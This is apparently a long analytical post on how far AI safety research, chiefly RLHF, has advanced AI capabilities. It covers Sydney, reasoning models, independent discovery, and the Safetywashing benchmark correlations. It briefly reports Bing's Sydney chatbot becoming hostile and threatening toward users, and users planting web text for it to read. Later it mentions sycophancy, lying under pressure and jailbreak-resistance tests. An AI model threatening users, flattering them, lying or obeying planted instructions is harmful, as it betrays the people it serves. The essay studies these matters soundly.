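Microsoft seemed to provide a test of that in February 2023, when it added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. Users found that the chatbot, whose internal name was Sydney, could become hostile and threatening. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had built it without RLHF. Habryka took this as new evidence for his view, reasoning that Microsoft had used the next best method and the result was not a viable product. He predicted that the company would need RLHF to fix it.

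In the discussion that followed, one commenter blamed poor supervised training, noting that Sydney repeated itself a great deal while text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had used RLHF. Habryka accepted that low-quality data was a plausible cause but was sceptical, and offered to bet that any fix using only supervised training would still fail far worse than ChatGPT. Another commenter observed that Sydney could read search results, which ChatGPT could not do at the time. Some users planted text on the web for Sydney to find, a kind of attack that ordinary accuracy tests don't cover.

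Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4. This did not show how Microsoft or OpenAI had fine-tuned the model, so Gwern's account of the training remained an inference. Because nobody outside the companies knows whether they used RLHF, or how much, the chatbot is poor evidence about what happens without it.

Sydney ran on a more capable model than ChatGPT but was a worse product. The fault in its fine-tuning, whatever it was, reduced its commercial value without making the underlying model less capable. Microsoft's first remedy was simply to limit conversations to five exchanges, because the strangest behaviour tended to appear in long ones. This supports Christiano's view that cruder methods can fix a good deal, though a chatbot with such a limit is less useful than one that doesn't need it.

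### What reasoning models took from RLHF

The 2023 argument was about chatbots that answered immediately. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that work through a problem at length before answering, and these models are much better at mathematics and programming. If this training was developed from RLHF, then RLHF could have contributed far more to capability than the InstructGPT results suggest.

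*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how the usual post-training recipe changed. In 2022 and 2023, it followed InstructGPT's sequence of supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning. By 2024, open recipes had replaced the middle of that sequence with direct preference optimisation, which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model, and had added reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards at the end. Companies with closed models still used many stages of RLHF. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning central to the process. By 2026, recipes involved training many specialist models, in some cases so that a single model could learn from several of them.

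RLHF's clearest contribution to training with verifiable rewards is the training loop, which can stay the same except for where the score comes from. DeepSeek also kept a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which Ziegler and colleagues had used when they applied RLHF to GPT-2. By the time anyone tried training with verifiable rewards on a large scale, several years of RLHF had shown that reinforcement learning could work on large language models without ruining them.

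The algorithms came mostly from ordinary reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO, which John Schulman and others at the company had published in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. DeepSeek trained R1 with a variant called GRPO. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with the group's average, so there is no need to train a second network to predict the score. Programs had also learned from automatic rewards, such as game scores and wins at Go, long before anyone applied reinforcement learning to a chatbot.

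Language-model researchers were also using automatic checks before ChatGPT. Davidson and colleagues describe a system from 2022 that wrote its own programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions, and fine-tuned the model on those that worked. On its own tests, this helped the smallest model more than a 22-fold increase in training would have. In a related experiment, a model solved 7.5 per cent of problems before fine-tuning, 21.5 per cent after training on unchecked solutions and 38.2 per cent after training on checked ones. The fine-tuning was supervised and needed no human ratings, so reasoning training had at least one precursor outside RLHF.

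The contribution of software and staff is harder to trace. Christiano recalled that the team Irving started in 2018 had to build significant infrastructure before it could run RLHF on language models, and OpenAI could reuse such experience when it trained reasoning models. DeepSeek presumably had to rely on published papers and code. People also moved both into and out of RLHF work. Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was by Christiano's account a reinforcement-learning researcher who turned to language models because GPT-3 had done so well. He brought his expertise to RLHF from outside, so it should not count as a contribution of safety research to reasoning models.

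Human feedback did have one direct use in reasoning. In 2023 OpenAI researchers paid people to mark each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems. They collected about 800,000 labels and trained a second model to predict them. When this second model chose among many attempted solutions, it picked correct ones about 8 percentage points more often than a version trained only on final answers. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this gain was worth an eightfold increase in training compute. DeepSeek reported that its own attempts to reward individual steps had not worked well enough to keep, although the method had looked like a promising way to build reasoning models.

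### R1-Zero

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released with R1 in January 2025, is the best evidence that reasoning training does not need human feedback. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model without any supervised fine-tuning first. The rewards came from simple rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning in the required place. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

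Gains of that size on hard problems are much larger than the gain from RLHF on GPT-4's exam results, which rose from 73.7 to 74.0 per cent. They also came from a process that used neither human comparisons of answers nor a reward model trained on people's choices.

However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning on readable examples and a later stage that used reward models of human preferences to make the model more helpful and less harmful. Human feedback had much the same role as in InstructGPT, making an able model pleasant and reliable, while most of the new ability came from training on checked answers.

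R1-Zero may still have benefited indirectly from RLHF. By 2024 the web contained many chatbot-written answers, and a model pre-trained on web text would have learned from some of them. DeepSeek's researchers had also read the RLHF literature and knew that reinforcement learning on language models could work. An experiment in 2025 can show that an RLHF step is unnecessary, but not how long researchers would have taken to discover the method if RLHF had never existed.

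### How the total changes with credit for reasoning

If reasoning training owes something to RLHF, RLHF's contribution to AI progress depends partly on how much that training has contributed. The two annual estimates of algorithmic progress that include post-training, 3.5-fold and about tenfold, give a rough range. If pre-training accounts for a threefold gain in either estimate and computing power grows about 4.5-fold a year, post-training would account for about 6 per cent of overall progress on the lower estimate and 30 per cent on the higher, measured in logarithms as before.

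These figures are upper limits for reasoning alone, because post-training also includes tool use, better data and much else. The table shows what RLHF's share of all AI progress would be if it accounted for different fractions of the post-training gains.

| Fraction of post-training gains credited to RLHF | If post-training supplies 6% of progress | If it supplies 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.6% | 3% |
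| Half | 3% | 15% |
| All | 6% | 30% |

R1-Zero makes the bottom row implausible. Half is also hard to defend, because the algorithms, the automatic rewards and many of the staff came from elsewhere. A tenth seems more reasonable for a method that supplied the training loop and years of practical experience, but that is a judgement and no one has measured it. At a tenth, RLHF's share of recent progress would be between about 0.5 and 3 per cent. The upper figure is well above the 0.3 per cent speed-up that Christiano's guesses imply for the whole safety field, but not all of it would count as an incidental gain from safety research, because product teams and ordinary reinforcement-learning researchers did much of the later work on RLHF.

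RLHF's share of the credit for AI progress also differs from the time it saved. If RLHF brought every later post-training advance forward by three months, while chips and pre-training kept to their schedule, overall progress would be about 27 days ahead on the higher estimate and about five days ahead on the lower one. If it brought them forward by a year, the gain would be between three weeks and three and a half months. All but the lowest of these figures are far more than the few days that Christiano guessed for his own work between 2017 and 2020. He was guessing at one person's effect, before reasoning models existed, so the comparison does not show that he was wrong at the time. But it does mean that an estimate based only on chatbots leaves out what could be the largest part of RLHF's effect.

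## Whether others would have done the same work soon after

How much RLHF sped up AI depends on how long others would have taken to develop it. Christiano thought they would have done so soon, because any company that sells AI wants it to do what customers ask.

### The market-efficiency argument

If a technique makes AI products better, companies can make money by finding it. A safety researcher may find it first, but a company would have found it soon afterwards, so the researcher's work only makes it available slightly earlier. The more the technique is worth, the more people should be looking for it and the shorter the gap should be. The argument is therefore strongest for the most valuable techniques, which are the ones that worry critics most. In his January 2023 essay, Christiano wrote that RLHF was becoming more important over time, but that it was also becoming more certain that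 other people would have developed it.

The argument holds only if developers notice the opportunity, have the skill and data to pursue it, and are free to act on it. Any of these conditions can fail. For example, most machine-learning researchers once dismissed human feedback as impractical, and a company won't look for a method that its own experts think can't work, however profitable it would be.

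Skill and data are a bigger obstacle for universities than for rich companies. One reader of OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarising said that the team's careful work with its human raters was nothing new. Other researchers wanted to work that way but lacked the time and money, so they hired online crowdworkers instead. Universities might have needed years to match OpenAI's data, whereas Google could have paid for similar data at once.

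A company may also have a good system and decide not to release it widely. Google announced its chatbot LaMDA in May 2021 but offered the public only a restricted trial before ChatGPT appeared. Such caution may not hold a technique back for long, because frustrated staff can leave and use it elsewhere. Two of LaMDA's creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022.

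A mistaken belief may last longer than a lack of money or too much caution, because nobody has a reason to test it. With RLHF, though, safety researchers had a reason unrelated to profit.

### An older version of the argument

Habryka recalled hearing the argument used differently before ChatGPT. He had spent about two years telling people that RLHF was removing a commercial bottleneck. He said they replied that it probably wasn't, because otherwise more capabilities researchers would be working on it. He thought Christiano had been one of them, but said he might be misremembering the details. He also recalled people saying that the work might well not happen without them.

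Christiano answered that he had never thought RLHF would go undeveloped. He said his team did it before it was a big deal commercially, and that someone else would have done it later, when it mattered.

The two versions of the argument run in opposite directions. Before ChatGPT, people inferred that RLHF was not worth much because companies lacked interest in it. In 2023, Christiano inferred that companies would soon have developed it because its value was growing. Both inferences assume that companies recognise valuable methods. If Habryka is right that they overlooked RLHF in 2021, the first inference was wrong and the second becomes doubtful. Christiano can defend both inferences only if RLHF was worth little at the time and became valuable later, as models improved.

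### Who else was working on it

Habryka pointed out that, apart from Anthropic, no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF pipeline in what he counted as the 1.5 years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought Anthropic should not count because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the interval was two and a half years. This helps his case, because rivals had longer to act. But they also needed a model good enough to be worth training this way. Google had one by May 2021, when it announced LaMDA, so for Google 1.5 years is about right.

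Google came close to RLHF with LaMDA. Crowdworkers rated LaMDA's replies for qualities such as good sense and safety, and Google fine-tuned the model to predict their ratings. LaMDA then wrote several candidate replies to each message, discarded those it predicted to be unsafe and sent the best remaining one. Google did not use reinforcement learning. Another Google group published FLAN, its work on instruction tuning, in September 2021. Both groups came mainly from ordinary language research rather than AI safety.

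DeepMind used RLHF to train Sparrow, a chatbot it described in September 2022 but did not release. Sparrow learned from people's choices between answers and from their attempts to make it break a list of rules. Geoffrey Irving, one of the project's senior researchers, had worked on OpenAI's RLHF team. DeepMind was already interested in the method before he arrived, and its researchers had co-written the 2017 paper with Christiano. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, published work on an assistant trained with RLHF in April 2022. One of its founders, Dario Amodei, had been Christiano's manager on the 2017 project.

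So the main laboratories using RLHF on chatbots before ChatGPT all had links to the original project. Outside them, the best evidence of parallel work comes from universities. In September 2019, the same month that Ziegler and colleagues published their work on GPT-2, a group led from the Technical University of Darmstadt published a similar system for summarising text. It learned a reward from human ratings of summaries, then used that reward to train a summariser. The group could have read the 2017 paper, so their work may not have been fully independent, and their system was far from a general assistant. Still, their work makes it hard to believe that only OpenAI's safety team would have thought of combining human ratings, reinforcement learning and text.

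Christiano drew a similar conclusion from talking to many people at OpenAI before he began work on RLHF. He thought it was never remotely plausible that nobody would try reinforcement learning on language models. If people had not adopted RLHF, he thought the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. He might have had in mind methods like LaMDA's ranking of candidate replies.

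Christiano's main example was John Schulman, the head of the ChatGPT team, who he thought would have built RLHF or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman was himself motivated by safety. He thought Schulman would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this, saying that Schulman wanted to make useful things. In August 2024 Schulman moved to Anthropic and said he wanted to focus more on alignment, which fits Habryka's description of him but does not show what he would have done in 2021.

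The two were partly answering different questions. If Christiano alone had chosen another career, Amodei, Irving, Schulman and DeepMind's researchers would still have been in the field, and the delay would probably have been short. If everyone who worried about advanced AI had stayed out of the field, most of those people would have been missing too, leaving companies such as Google and Meta and a few university groups to do the work. Safety research's share of AI progress depends on the delay in this second case, which would have been longer, and Schulman is a poor example of someone who would have kept that delay short.

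Other companies could have copied RLHF well before ChatGPT. OpenAI published the method for language models in 2019 and a much better version in September 2020, but few companies copied it over the next two years. OpenAI itself took more than two years to get from the 2020 paper to ChatGPT. This slow adoption is consistent with Christiano's claim that RLHF was not yet worth much, but also with most companies failing to see its value.

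### The field's reluctance to spend on scale

Christiano himself gives an example of AI companies missing a large opportunity. He complains that the field underrates spending on bigger models, largely because of sociological and institutional factors. Google had invented the Transformer and had plenty of chips, but decided not to scale up language models aggressively. OpenAI, where some people who worried about safety pushed for scale, trained GPT-3 first. Google's larger PaLM followed in April 2022, nearly two years later.

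If the best-placed company in the world could miss that opportunity, those who argue from market efficiency need to explain why companies would not have missed RLHF. Christiano regards RLHF, like bigger models, as an example of not being clever, so researchers who undervalued bigger models as dull might have undervalued RLHF for the same reason.

The two cases do differ in cost. Training a model like GPT-3 takes a lot of money and the approval of senior managers, while adding RLHF to it costs little by comparison. A few enthusiasts inside a large company could have tried RLHF without persuading anyone to risk a large sum. GPT-3's success also drew attention to language models, so researchers had better reasons to try RLHF after 2020 than before.

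### How often people make the same discovery

Historians have collected many cases of people making the same discovery independently, such as Newton and Leibniz with calculus. The sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), and observed that scholars had kept rediscovering the pattern itself since at least the early nineteenth century. A list of examples can't show how common independent discovery is, but Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure the rate.

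In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. The figure is similar in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins, where more than one team had worked independently on 2.9 per cent of proteins. Duplicated work is easy to find in that field because researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication. The rate for US patents was far lower, at 0.02 per cent of successful applications, even if every formal dispute over who invented something first is counted as simultaneous invention.

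Clancy used these rates to estimate how long it would take someone else to publish an idea if its first discoverer gave up. If the chance of that happening is 2 to 3 per cent each year, the chance that nobody has published the idea after twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. But important ideas attract more people. In the protein database, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy therefore also tried an annual chance of 10 per cent, which lowers the twenty-year figure to 12 per cent.

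The same arithmetic shows how strong a claim it is that others would have developed something soon.

| Chance each year that someone else succeeds | Wait until the odds are even | Chance that nobody has succeeded after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 27 years | 95% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 81% |
| 50% | 1 year | 25% |
| 75% | 6 months | 6% |

Expecting a delay of about six months for RLHF means assuming that the other developers had a 75 per cent chance of producing it in any given year. That is far above anything in Clancy's review, but AI companies in 2022 were far richer and more competitive than university biology departments in the 1990s, so the review's figures are a poor guide to the actual delay. They do show that being sure someone would have developed RLHF eventually is no reason to think they would have done it within months.

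Isolation between countries offers another test of whether others would have made the same discovery, because it stops them from reading about it. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stumped by a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. But the overall quality of American mathematics did not obviously change much when Soviet work became available, possibly because both sides had already found the most important ideas.

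Clancy concluded that ideas are most at risk of long neglect when their importance becomes clear only in retrospect, because few people are looking for them. RLHF was such an idea in 2017, but much less so by 2022, because OpenAI was already selling models trained on human judgements. Safety researchers were therefore hardest to replace in the early years, when the method had little commercial use.

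### How quickly developers copy each other

AI companies catch up with each other much faster than the slower rates in the table suggest. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI compares this gap in ability to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

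The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Overall figures may also be too low, because companies can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If that applies to Epoch AI's index, the lag would be nearly eight months instead of four.

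These lags measure how long followers take to match the leaders' overall ability, not how long they would take to discover a particular technique independently. A follower knows that the result is possible, can read what the leader publishes and can often train on the leader's outputs. Researchers without these advantages may spend years on approaches that don't work, or may never start looking for the technique.

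Reasoning models are somewhere in between. OpenAI previewed its first, o1, in September 2024 and said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, but did not publish the details. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published its own reinforcement-learning method. Both had to work out a good deal themselves, but they knew what to aim for.

RLHF spread quickly once ChatGPT had shown its value. Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT, and trained it with RLHF on more than a million human comparisons. So a large company that wanted RLHF could adopt it in well under a year when the method was already published. Without safety researchers, it would also have had to develop the method and decide that it was worth using.

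How long that decision would have taken depends on what made ChatGPT popular. If Christiano is right that supervised training on written dialogues would have done nearly as well, the rush to build chatbots would have begun at about the same time without RLHF, and companies competing to improve them would soon have tried reinforcement learning. If Habryka is right that a chatbot without RLHF would have been too unreliable, the rush might have started much later. A delay of one or two years seems plausible, given how close Google was and how slowly companies copied the published method, but a delay of a few months is also possible. According to the earlier estimate of RLHF's influence on later training methods, even a one-year delay would have set overall progress back by no more than about three and a half months.

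### Why a short delay also reduces the benefit

If others would soon have developed RLHF, safety researchers did little harm by developing it first, but also little good. One critic argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF either made no difference, because people would have done it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities.

Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that in most of science and engineering this is the main effect any work has. He argued that by the critic's reasoning, scaling up language models would do no harm either, since someone else would have done it. He also rejected the other half of the dilemma, saying that even if nobody else would have developed RLHF, one would still have to weigh the harm against the good.

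He is right that the dilemma fails, but a short delay is still no argument in favour of the work. Suppose safety researchers bring a method forward by $D$ months, and each month does an amount of good $b$ for safety and an amount of harm $h$ through faster capabilities. The net effect is

$$D\,(b - h)$$

A smaller $D$ reduces the good and the harm in the same proportion, so work that was harmful on balance becomes less harmful but not beneficial.

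Christiano's case is better if the two delays differ. Let $D_s$ be the months by which safety researchers can start their follow-up work sooner, and $D_c$ the months by which companies have better products sooner. The net effect is then

$$D_s\,b - D_c\,h$$

His claim that his team developed RLHF before it mattered commercially means that $D_s$ was much longer than $D_c$. Suppose other developers would have applied RLHF to language models in 2022 and sold a chatbot trained with it in mid-2023. Safety researchers, who had the method in 2019, would then have gained about three years to study its failures, while the product would have arrived only about seven months sooner. The good would outweigh the harm as long as a month of faster products did no more than five times as much harm as a month of earlier safety work did good.

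The benefit of the early years is less clear. Christiano hoped the early work would let researchers move on to more ambitious methods, such as debate, where AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer. He had expected these methods to start producing interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and later said he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work did poorly with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only afterwards. Christiano called this the most compelling argument against the value of his early work. Safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches better suited to small models. So $D_s$ may have been long, but $b$ was low for much of it.

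A head start matters more if the later steps must be done in order, as Soares argues is true of some alignment research in *A note about differential technological development*. Starting three years late would then mean finishing three years late, however many people joined in. But Soares was writing about developing new theories, whereas the follow-ups to RLHF seem to have needed larger models. An earlier start does not make larger models available sooner unless safety researchers build them.

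Christiano also said that his team had done the work differently from how others might have. He wanted to steer developers towards a clean, flexible method and away from cruder ones, some of which give them no way to change what the model is rewarded for. That benefit could last long after everyone else had caught up. The downside could last as well, because developers also needed a reward they could change in order to train reasoning models.

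In another discussion, a commenter worried that safety researchers were doing companies' work for them. The commenter reasoned that companies would develop RLHF anyway, because their products would embarrass them without it, and that developing it for them would free their staff for other capability work. Christiano thought RLHF was spreading faster than it otherwise would have, and counted this as a success. In his January 2023 essay, he described its effect on companies' bottom line as minor. If faster adoption did a lot of good by getting companies to use a safer method, it probably also helped them sell their models sooner, which should be counted against it.

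## Capability gains from other kinds of safety research

RLHF is one of many methods safety researchers have worked on. If most of the others also made models more capable, safety research could account for a large share of AI progress even if RLHF added little. If few of them did, RLHF probably accounts for most of safety research's contribution.

### Measuring side effects project by project

Dan Hendrycks, the commenter who blamed an alignment team for ChatGPT's early arrival, runs a research non-profit called the Center for AI Safety. He thinks anyone who claims that a method makes AI safer should also test how it affects general capability. If it raises capability, he thinks safety researchers should leave it to others, who have commercial reasons to pursue it anyway.

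Hendrycks gave the example of image classifiers. Nets that label ordinary photographs more accurately also tend to be better at noticing strange images, a skill called anomaly detection. A researcher can therefore report progress on anomaly detection just by building a better classifier. But when Hendrycks extended the trend to perfect accuracy, anomaly detection reached only about 88 per cent on his measure. Improving on that would require methods that raise detection at a given level of accuracy, and he wanted safety researchers to look for them.

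He thought that more than a dozen lines of research could advance without raising general capability, including most work on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) and on hidden backdoors. The list could change with the evidence. He wrote that if robustness research ever became the best way to improve accuracy, many capabilities researchers would take it up, and safety researchers should work on something else.

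Christiano's objection, that ten units of safety with one of capability are better than one unit of safety with none, follows from his habit of subtracting harm from benefit. If a unit of capability does X times as much harm as a unit of safety does good, the first project wins whenever

$$10 - X > 1$$

So the purer project is better only if X is above 9. Hendrycks agreed that the underlying goal is a better ratio of safety to capability, but he didn't trust researchers to judge the trade-off. Christiano thought the stricter rule would permanently rule out whole areas of research. He had more sympathy for a rule against training bigger models to study them sooner, because researchers can do that work later, when the models exist anyway.

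The strict rule's drawbacks depend on how many good projects pass its test, and in discussing this Hendrycks and Christiano partly meant different things by the same words. Hendrycks used "general capabilities" to mean abilities that help with almost any task. He excluded specialised uses such as climate modelling, as well as commercial value, which Christiano counted among the side effects in this exchange. A method that stops a model from lying about what it believes would pass Hendrycks's test because it doesn't add to the model's knowledge, but Christiano would expect it to help sell the model.

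Hendrycks wanted finer categories. For example, he divided truthfulness into accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (having the right degree of confidence in them) and honesty (reporting them faithfully). He counted accuracy as a capability and the other two as safety goals, so a project on "truthful AI" could be capabilities work or safety work, depending on which of the three it improves.

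### How *Safetywashing* compared safety with capability

Hendrycks was the senior author of *Safetywashing*, which measured the link between capability and safety benchmarks, rather than individual projects. The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to mean zero and variance one. It then found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, called the first principal component. This combination explained about 71 per cent of the variation among the models, and the team used each model's position on it as that model's capability score.

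The team then ranked the models by capability and on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

Here is an invented example with five models and two capability tests. When the results of two tests are positively correlated, the first principal component weights them equally, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled results divided by $\sqrt{2}$.

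| Model | Knowledge test | Mathematics test | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 35 | −1.81 | 30 | 55 |
| Q | 50 | 45 | −0.77 | 45 | 70 |
| R | 60 | 40 | −0.54 | 40 | 40 |
| S | 70 | 60 | 1.04 | 55 | 65 |
| T | 80 | 70 | 2.08 | 60 | 50 |

For $n$ models without ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

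where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. On the truthfulness test only Q and R swap places, so $\sum d^2$ is 2 and the correlation is 90 per cent. On resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), $\sum d^2$ is 26 and the correlation is −30 per cent. *Safetywashing* would treat the truthfulness test as largely another capability test, and the jailbreak test as measuring something else.

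In the real data, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other, so the team regarded a safety benchmark with a similar correlation as hard to tell apart from them. It called any correlation under 40 per cent low. The table gives some of the results, with every test scored so that higher is safer.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|
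| Understanding long passages (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Everyday moral judgements (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Multi-turn conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 77.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| Calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |
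| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Scores on tests of whether a model recognises right and wrong tended to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves often did not. The choice of metric could matter as much as the subject. Calibration error had only a 20.1 per cent correlation with accuracy, but the Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 per cent correlation because it also improves when a model gets more answers right.

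### What a correlation across models leaves open

These figures describe models and do not show that safety research makes them more capable. Larger models do better on both TruthfulQA and mathematics, so the two scores would rise together even if safety research had contributed to neither. Truthfulness and capability can also move in opposite directions within a single model. In the InstructGPT experiment, RLHF made GPT-3's answers on TruthfulQA much more truthful but made its reading comprehension worse.

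A low correlation between safety and capability scores also doesn't rule out capability gains from the research. Someone might invent a training algorithm to make models resist jailbreaks, and others might then use it to teach models mathematics. Jailbreak resistance would remain unrelated to capability across models, but the research would have produced a capability gain. RLHF's main contribution to reasoning models was a training loop, and comparing benchmark scores could not have revealed that contribution.

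A better test would apply the safety method to a single model and measure safety and capability before and after. *Safetywashing* argues that this would be hard to rely on in practice. Researchers can agree to hold the model constant, but if a benchmark becomes popular, they face strong pressure to raise the score by any means. For example, early research on robustness to corrupted images used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later work gradually moved away from them.

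That is one way safety benchmarks could encourage capability work. The paper also describes researchers presenting ordinary capability work as safety to win grants, and readers assuming that anything from a famous safety researcher must be about safety. If the paper is right, some apparent capability gains from safety research come from deliberate capability work labeled as safety, and should not count as incidental.

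The correlations are more useful for deciding what to work on. If a property improves whenever models get bigger, companies will improve it anyway, and safety researchers who work on it add little to safety. But the correlations can change. Hendrycks and his co-authors noted that TruthfulQA had been less closely tied to scale among weaker models, and thought sycophancy might also become more closely tied to scale as models improve.

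### Later studies of safety benchmarks

Some of the same researchers then built *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test meant to measure whether models lie under pressure separately from whether their beliefs are correct. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025) examined how readily models behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability.

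Other studies question whether "safety" is a single property with a single relationship to capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and concluded that they measure three separate abilities. Three factors explained 77 per cent of the variation, while one general factor explained only 47 per cent. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. The accuracy version of BBQ, a bias test, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Developers often report it as their only measure of bias, so a company could announce progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

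Correlations based on only a few models can also be misleading. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. In the first seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between correctly recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the team repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

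*Safetywashing* used more models than that, but its weaker correlations are still imprecise. A rough calculation for 26 models puts the correlation with capability between about 60 and 92 per cent for TruthfulQA, and between about −64 and +11 per cent for human jailbreaks. The real ranges are probably wider, because several models came from the same developers. It is therefore fairly certain that TruthfulQA scores rise with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks might be unrelated to capability or might get much worse as models improve.

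None of these studies measures what a safety project added to a model. Measuring that requires tracing particular results from the research into the systems companies build.

### Induction heads and the H3 architecture

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and other interpretability researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, small parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. They argued that these heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

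In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used that finding to design a new architecture. A Transformer's attention mechanism compares each piece of text with all the earlier pieces, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models instead carry a running summary forward, so their computation grows almost in proportion to the length. They would need less computation for long texts, but they had been worse than Transformers at language.

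The team suspected that state-space models were bad at the kind of recall that induction heads perform, and tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model sees a string of letters with a special marker in the middle and again at the end, and has to give the letter that followed the first marker. In the second, it has to remember several letter-number pairs.

| Design | Induction-head task | Remembering pairs | Perplexity on web text |
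|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state-space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 (new design) | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. H3 has one component that stores recent text, another that keeps information for longer, and a multiplication step that compares the two. These additions fixed the recall problem and closed most of the gap with the Transformer.

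This is a documented case of interpretability influencing a new design. The critic who cited Christiano's work on human feedback also named this paper when he predicted that interpretability would be the next safety field to advance capabilities. But it is hard to tell how much the influence helped. The second task, remembering pairs, came from ordinary machine-learning research and exposed a similar weakness, so the team might have found the problem without the work on induction heads.

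The paper's most striking result also depends less on H3 than it seems to. A mixed model with two attention layers and H3 everywhere else reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the Transformer. But the older Gated State Spaces design reached 19.8 with the same two attention layers, so most of the improvement over the Transformer did not require H3. The team also developed a faster way to run these models on modern chips, which had nothing to do with interpretability.

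In December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, published Mamba, which combined H3's layer with another standard component, and they again tested their design on an induction-head task. Several companies then released models that mix Mamba layers with attention, including AI21's Jamba in 2024 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0 in 2025. These models' main advantage is that they process long texts more efficiently. None of them was among the most capable models of its time, and the companies with the most capable models mostly keep their architectures secret.

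### Using interpretability in training

In early 2023 Hendrycks wrote that he could not name a case in which interpretability research had made a leading model more accurate. He also had the impression that researchers who build models weren't getting useful ideas from it. Christiano thought its effects on capabilities were often far from zero, especially when the work substantially improves understanding of what models are doing, but he gave no example. H3, which had appeared a few weeks earlier, fits Christiano's expectation. It doesn't contradict Hendrycks's claim about leading models, because it was a small experimental model.

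Researchers have started to use interpretability in training. In August 2025 Anthropic described persona vectors, patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or making things up. Adding such a pattern to a model during fine-tuning made the model less likely to acquire the trait from bad training data. Anthropic reported little loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The method does not raise general capability.

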